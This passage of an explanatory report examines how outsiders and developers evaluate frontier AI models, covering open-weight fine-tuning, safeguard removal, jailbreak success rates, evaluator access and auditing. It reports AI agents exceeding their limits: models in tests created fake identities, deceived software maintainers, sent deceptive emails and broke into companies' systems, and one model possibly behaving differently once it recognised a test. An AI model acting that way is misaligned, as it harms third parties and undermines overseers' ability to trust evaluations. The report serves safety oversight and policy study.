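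The largest gap in the evidence on K3 concerns further training, as opposed to better prompting. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. According to kv.by's Russian-language report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test on newly discovered flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot then removed the cybersecurity material from the training of the version meant for public release, which still solved 81%.

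Moonshot taught the model new skills as well as drawing out old ones, so the jump does not mean that AISI and CAISI missed an ability K3 already had in July. Still, K3 improved this much in three months while staying at 2.8 trillion weights, and mostly without training aimed at hacking. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training, but a group with enough computing power could have started from the copy that Moonshot posted on 27 July.

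## Does publishing weights make evaluation harder?

Publishing a model's weights makes many tests easier to run, but testers also have a harder question to answer, because they have to judge every version of the model that other people could make for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Arguments about openness often confuse whether publishing weights makes a dangerous capability easier to find with whether it makes the capability more harmful. Publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, probably did both. Anthropic, a competitor, could test the model however it liked without asking Z.AI. About a month after the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build working attacks on software from start to finish. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's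 safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.AI could not withdraw the model in response because the weights were already public.

### Before and after release

Outsiders can learn no more about a future open-weight model than about a closed one until the developer posts the weights. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both went through such a period. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, it promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then "open-weight" described an intention, and nobody outside the company could check its figures.

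Once a model's weights have spread, its developer finds it harder to see how people use it, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This also makes evaluation harder, because a company that hosts its own model can learn from its customers. If many of them start asking for help with an attack the company never tested for, its staff may notice and investigate. Nobody collects this evidence from people running their own copies, so the developer will learn of a danger it missed only if outside researchers find it or somebody uses it and gets caught.

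A danger that evaluators miss may fade or persist, depending on the subject. Software makers can repair the flaws that a hacking model finds, and they can use the same model to look for them. But if a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it will still be able to in ten years, and cheaper computers will let more people run it.

### OpenAI's worst case

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. Developers had usually reported how often the released version of an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, but those rates are weak evidence of how the model will behave after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

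"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI researchers tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a copy that refused almost nothing and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near OpenAI's threshold for it.

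OpenAI's High threshold is the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, or increase another severe risk by a comparable amount. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold, so if the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, the researchers could infer that it was below the threshold too. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models to see how much it would add to what people could already download.

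In biology, the retrained version did about as well as these comparisons would have led OpenAI to hope.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how relevant to biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
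| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained version scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Testing the released version of a model can greatly understate what the model can do. On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the 20% baseline that OpenAI had set from human experts. The retrained version was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite being trained specifically for that.

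Training gpt-oss for hacking improved it very little. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model completed a single task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That may be practical for someone with a lot of money searching public code for flaws, but an attacker on a live network could hardly make that many attempts unnoticed.

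Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability beyond what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The test was much better than counting refusals, but it still gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, that their tools were simple, and that restoring the biology documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores. The margin in biology was also not wide, since OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area.

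The comparison with other open-weight models is probably biased in the opposite direction. The researchers did not retrain DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models, so they underestimated what people could make those models do. The study may therefore make gpt-oss look safer than it is while exaggerating how much it added beyond them.

### The gap grows with size

A month before OpenAI's study, FAR.AI, the research organisation that helped to run the sandbagging game, published a way to compare a model with and without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to five Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

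The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is the share of openly dangerous requests that a model agrees to answer, multiplied by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. This is meant to estimate how well the model would answer a dangerous question if asked, without using a public set of such questions with correct answers, which would itself be dangerous.

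The Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. For the largest model, that would give:

with safeguards: 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

without safeguards: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

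At the same 95%, the smallest model would reach about 0.52. Larger models contain more knowledge but also refuse more reliably, so the figure for released models stays low at almost every size. A tester who looks only at released models would see little change as the underlying danger grew. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

The measure is flawed because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. After correcting for this, a score of 55% corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% to knowing about 80%. The figure without safeguards would then double between the smallest and largest models, instead of rising by a little over half. Neither version measures whether the model could guide anyone through laboratory work. Even if the product of the two numbers is half as large for a model with 1 billion weights as for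 one with 405 billion, the smaller model is not half as useful to a weapon-maker.

Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering. They note that their measure may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. In some versions, removing the safeguards lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though the drop was smaller in larger models.

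Large models were harder to test. The team's eight data-centre chips could not handle the 405-billion-weight model in the normal way, so the researchers used a compressed copy and skipped one of their methods. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights. If the pattern holds, the models with the widest gap are also the ones that the fewest outsiders have the resources to measure.

### What further training has added since

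The most worrying evidence about altered versions since then comes from the developers' own products. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the base model. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.AI's figures. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within the shorter of two time budgets, while GLM-5.2 completed 29. Z.AI said hacking ability had grown faster than it expected.

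GLM-5.2's weights were already public when CAISI reported on it, four weeks before GLM-5.3 launched. As with Kimi K3, few outsiders could have repeated the further training, but a state might have.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the training was different. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on a few hundred hacking puzzles, and it kept failing because it lacked general skill as an agent. Z.AI and Moonshot trained their models more on a wide range of long tasks, and the models' hacking improved along with their other abilities. A company that retrains an open-weight model to program better could therefore make it better at hacking without intending to.

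Anthropic's tests support Z.AI's figures for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In July, Kimi K3 had achieved no full takeovers on the same 41 flaws. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that had weaker refusals and kept most of its normal abilities. Z.AI could not have done the same with Claude, because Claude's weights are not public.

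Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are unsafe. However, anyone with enough computing power can check its claims about GLM-5.3, and CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

### What does an open model add?

Releasing a dangerous model may make little difference if people could already do the same harm by other means. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models should ask about this marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines and closed models. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would not be able to intervene after release. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

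The answer depends heavily on the comparison that testers choose. Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This shows that K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier, but it shows that the release adds little risk only if a criminal could have got the same help from those closed models.

An open-weight model adds little to what a criminal can do if attackers can easily get the same help from an equally capable closed model, but it adds a great deal if the closed model's safeguards mostly hold. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models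 with their safeguards on. This is evidence that safeguards mostly hold, although it comes from Claude's developer and covers only simple attacks.

Assessing only marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each three points better at some dangerous task than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, but by the end the public has a model 30 points better than the one available before the first release. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Models improved fast enough in 2026 to make this a practical concern.

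Publishing weights also has benefits. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted there, says that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get. If so, safeguards on closed models keep out some of the people who would measure how dangerous the models are, though they can still do this work on open-weight models.

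### Delaying the weights, and leaving things out

One of the two main ways developers can reduce risk before publishing weights is to release the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Z.AI did delay the weights, but Concordia AI works with the company on risk management, so its praise is not entirely independent.

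The delay gave Z.AI time for testing, but much of the protection it described would not last once the weights were published. Z.AI said it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Only the refusal training is in the weights, and Anthropic's researchers often got past it. The licence also requires certain large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.AI, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). This may make careless businesses take more care, but criminals are unlikely to comply.

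Two weeks may also have been too short for defenders. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had used its systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. At launch, 53 were public, and Z.AI was keeping most of the others secret while it notified the projects. Once the weights were out, an attacker could use the same model to look for the unrepaired flaws. Anthropic gave defenders more time by letting selected organisations use Mythos Preview while keeping its weights private. Its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before models such as GLM-5.3 arrived.

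The other way is to keep hazardous material out of the training, so that the published weights have fewer dangerous abilities to uncover. Moonshot did this for K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its staff had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with further training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. They removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

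Moonshot compared the public version of its model with an unfiltered one on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. Filtering cut the score from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it could still attack most of the targets. As Maier says, few developers publish a comparison like this, and its results are more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests.

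Outsiders can check only part of the comparison, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. They can test the public weights on software flaws of their own choosing. The comparison also does not show how much effort someone else would need to teach the public version the missing skills. That version already has the programming ability that hacking depends on, which is probably why filtering did not achieve more.

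Filtering might work better for biology, because programming practice does not teach virology, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Once neither model refused, they did about equally well on the biology tests. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, and Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering can build safeguards that resist later tampering.

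### Would a ban help?

Semafor reported that in July 2026 the US government was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and Beijing was promising to retaliate. The American debate mixes several worries, some of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that a model's safety depends on who owns and operates the server it runs on. This is a good answer to an American company worried about sending its data to China, since it can run the weights on its own servers, but it doesn't address the risk of criminals running the weights themselves.

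In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Gardels that the spread of open models worried him more, and that developers must build in safeguards that malicious people cannot undo. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably, so requiring it before weights are published would, for now, amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models.

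Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He also dislikes the idea of a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. His argument about availability is strong for capabilities that people can already download, but it does not apply to the next one, which nobody has published yet. The developers closest to reaching that capability, and their governments, will decide whether to release it. In October China proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. How broadly officials interpret those terms may affect Chinese open-weight models more than any American policy.

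Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told an audience in Los Angeles that open weights spread knowledge quickly and that their permanence is an advantage. The White House had recently cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which it later restored. Governments elsewhere saw that they could lose access to a closed American model overnight, but that nobody could take away weights they had already downloaded. This permanence also prevents a developer from correcting a mistake in the copies others have downloaded.

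A ban on publishing weights would make some evaluations harder. Without published weights, Anthropic's researchers could not have made their altered copy of GLM-5.3, and FAR.AI would have had to ask Meta and Alibaba before measuring the gap in ten models. Developers could let evaluators do such work privately, but they would then decide who did it.

Schmidt also proposes that the United States and China tell each other whenever one of them is about to train something completely new at the frontier. This would cover models still in training, which published weights cannot reveal.

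## Who can test a closed model, and on what terms?

An outsider needs the developer's permission to test a closed model. Every customer has limited permission, and a few organisations have much more. The developer decides which version each tester uses, for how long and with how much background information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that deeper access is usually arranged through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence what the testers examine, when, and what they publish.

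Nobody outside can therefore list everyone's terms exactly, but companies, governments and testers have disclosed enough for a rough comparison.

| Who | What they can use | When, and for how long | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | The released model, with its filters on | After release, until the company withdraws the model or closes the account | Whatever they choose to post |
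| Selected customers, such as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing | A restricted model, for defending their own systems | Before everyone else, sometimes by months | Their accounts of how useful it was |
| Specialist testers, such as Irregular (hacking) and SecureBio (biology) | Whatever the contract allows | Often before release | Mostly scores in the developers' own reports |
| METR, which measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception | Unreleased models, sometimes with their written reasoning | Days or weeks before release | Their own reports, or passages in the developer's |
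| The UK's AISI | Unreleased models, sometimes with hacking filters off | Under a week in one 2025 case | Reports on some models |
| The US government's CAISI | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Up to 30 days under a 2026 arrangement | Very little about American models |

### What testers see that customers do not

Safeguards make the biggest difference to what testers can measure. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers frequently supply models with weaker safeguards or none so that officials can measure the full risk. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased leading models. It can also test in classified settings.

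What testers learn without the filters matters if somebody later finds a way past them or steals the weights.

In hacking tests in July 2026, AISI researchers switched off important safety filters on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave both models internet access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tricked people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI traced them all to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets. If a customer had run the same tests, the filters would probably have stopped the models before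 any of this happened.

Specialist testers can also run the same test on models from several companies. Irregular does this with CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs and the older Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Irregular has confirmed that the figures are comparable between companies. But outsiders can't run the test themselves, and they see a score only if the developer publishes it.

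Some useful tests need no special access to a model. In partnership with CAISI, the data company Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses and put them to about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models got roughly 67% right. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private, as CAISI did with PortBench. But companies limit how fast customers can send questions, so a tester may get too few runs to be sure of the result.

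### Less than a week

Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations.

Apollo found that the model rarely deceived people, but worried that it might have recognised the tests and changed its behaviour because of them. It takes time to design tests that a model doesn't recognise and to check a suspicious result with a different method.

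Companies that have signed the Code commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify which methods belong to each. A company could let evaluators question the model for 20 days, give them no other access or information, and still argue that it had complied.

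Developers can reasonably object that a model may change a good deal in four weeks, so that evaluators end up reporting on a different version from the one customers get. This is mostly a reason to repeat the important tests on the final version, which takes far less time than designing them.

Evaluators also depend on the company for information they can't check. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, it got more information than most evaluators had, including the model's written reasoning. But on OpenAI's own tests, it received only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is a fairly weak assurance, because it could be true even if OpenAI had worrying results on a subject METR had not tested.

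### Washington's 30 days

In June 2026 President Trump created a separate route for the US government through an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give officials access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. That is about 21 working days, close to the European period, but it is a maximum for the government, while the European figure is a minimum for evaluators.

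The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require a licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability and a classified benchmarking process.

Leading developers agreed to the detailed framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan reports that the administration did not plan to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still secret in September. People familiar with the framework told reporters that it covers only closed models, and that officials want to test them when they are as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing late lets officials see nearly the same model as the public will, but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems officials find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complained, "If only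 tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

The British government came close to losing access while the US government gained it. In September AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all the models. AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, and Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

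The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent head, its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

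Even before that, CAISI published unevenly. Among the publications that NIST listed up to June 2026, the recent reports on particular models covered DeepSeek's. The joint British and American tests of unreleased models dated from before June 2025, when the centre had yet another name. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July. American officials tested both American and Chinese models but mostly published their findings on the Chinese ones, which is part of why Chinese models look better understood.

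### Claude Mythos Preview

The hardest recent case for outsiders was Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, saying that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model to protect their own software. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

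Everyone else had to judge Anthropic's claims second-hand. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected the announcement was hype, because Anthropic was praising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". The sceptic also asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws, and how much humans had helped. These were fair questions that few people could answer.

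The AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few organizations able to test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its researchers called the model a step up over earlier ones, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. The model completed the whole attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which no other model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. But AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn stressed.

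### What Epoch AI could settle

In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the argument using all the public information. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and building an attack on a known flaw as separate abilities.

Epoch combined the results of about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models build attacks, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

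The exercise also explained why informed people had disagreed. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, from partway through development, that was close to GPT-5.5. The Glasswing partners received a stronger version in April. Several benchmarks had also become too easy, so Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the top. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench showed the difference between them.

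Epoch could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws. Existing benchmarks of that skill had become too easy, so Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may have come from more searching, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to Project Glasswing, and people who spend much more on searching will find more flaws even with an older model.

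Other evidence pointed towards a smaller advance. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

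An experiment could have compared Mythos Preview with an older model more firmly by running both on the same code with the same budget and counting the real flaws each found. Any well-funded laboratory could run such a test on an open-weight model, but only Anthropic and those it had given access could run it on Mythos Preview. Epoch found no public comparison of this kind.

Even the better-supported half of Epoch's analysis relied on scores for Mythos Preview from organisations with access to the model, including Anthropic, AISI and the security company XBOW. Epoch had to read XBOW's scores off a graph and could not get more details. The public evidence on a closed model is limited to what people with access choose to publish, and here they published enough to assess one skill but too little to assess the other.

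### The block in June

Anthropic launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block hacking work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could only comply quickly by switching both models off for all customers. The order did not apply to Mythos Preview.

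The officials gave no details in their letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known ones. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that the US government, AISI and private firms had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a way to unlock its hacking abilities broadly.

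Amazon researchers had also been probing the safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the government before the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

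Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Ordinary users had little evidence for judging who was right, because the model was no longer available for anybody else to try it. An outsider's finding had led to very strong action, but that outsider was one of the world's largest companies, and its chief executive could speak directly to senior officials.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future ones. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 went only to US organisations the government had approved, according to Newsday.

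### Why developers hold back

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims or add expertise. Developers are cautious for several reasons. An evaluator with a version of the model that refuses nothing could misuse it, or lose it to someone who would. Deeper access can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from the token probabilities that an API returned. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supporting evaluators also takes staff away from other work, often just before a launch.

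Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries cope with the same problems. Banks and drug companies let inspectors read sensitive papers in supervised rooms, and an AI company can give evaluators accounts that expire, record what each one opens, and appoint one person to deal with them. They also argue that companies often invite outside evaluators when no law requires it, so the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weaker because it shows only that companies find the present, rather shallow access worthwhile.

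The events of summer 2026 gave developers a better reason to be cautious about outside testing than the old worries about trade secrets. In August it emerged that Irregular had misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, giving the model internet access, and that the model had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Tests by AISI, another trusted outside evaluator, had also reached real targets. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI itself was running, so keeping outside evaluators out would not have prevented that incident. Better-sealed test environments might have prevented all three. AISI is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring.

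### Examining weights without holding them

Structured access arrangements, like the one Casper and colleagues proposed, give evaluators deeper tools through a special interface but don't let them copy the weights. Evaluators could then do much of what they can do with published weights, but only while the developer keeps the interface open.

Testing a closed model through an interface has two weaknesses. First, if the interface gives testers enough gradients, they can in principle reconstruct part of the model. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting and logging requests. Second, the evaluators must trust that the model behind the interface is the one that customers will get.

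Cryptographers and chip designers have tools for both problems. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, so an evaluator's test could be run on a developer's model there without either side seeing the other's material. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. But enclaves still need all the parties online at once, and the proofs still take too much computation for very large models.

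CAISI is working on the idea with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of shared computation, under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The research covers cases in which the model, the data or the test itself has to stay confidential. Governments need to protect their tests as much as companies need to protect their models, because the questions in a classified weapons test, for instance, might help someone build a weapon.

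A good interface is of little use if every evaluator has to negotiate access to it from scratch. AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluators are examining. A company and an evaluator who both accept the standard have less to negotiate, but it doesn't specify how much access is enough for a particular test, which is where they are most likely to disagree. In July 2026, according to AISI, government testing bodies from several countries completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators.

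### Auditors

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* recounts. Brundage and colleagues want to replace this self-assessment with something like financial auditing. Independent auditors would check a company's safety claims against confidential material, including computing budgets, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would look at the whole company, because a model can do harm inside it without reaching a customer.

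Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would see more and take less on trust, so a bare attestation like the one METR received would count for less. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level, partly because the tools for checking a model securely are not ready. Findings would expire when the model or its safeguards changed, which for a closed service can happen within days.

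Several of the proposal's many contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might get more work if companies adopted it. Their argument doesn't depend on that, but who pays auditors still matters, because an auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, stopping companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and having a separate body oversee the auditors. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the big developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then depend less on any single client, but their money would still come from the industry they judge.

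Auditors could publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Researchers would also get legal protection for testing in good faith, which might have helped Agarwal, whose access OpenAI revoked after the audit of Kimi K3. Most readers would still have to rely on someone else's account of what a closed model can do, but they would no longer have only the developer's account.

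## Do the companies themselves know what their models can do?

An auditor can learn from a company only what its staff have recorded or can work out. Eric Xu suggested perhaps only the US developers know how advanced their models are. They know a great deal that outsiders don't, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits he cannot predict what new abilities the next large improvement will bring.

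### Models nobody outside has used

METR got an unusually close look at one company's unreleased models in 2026. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 when it dealt with METR. Anthropic had finished training the earliest in July and the latest in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All three were better than any model the public had seen, as Luisa Rodriguez explained in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

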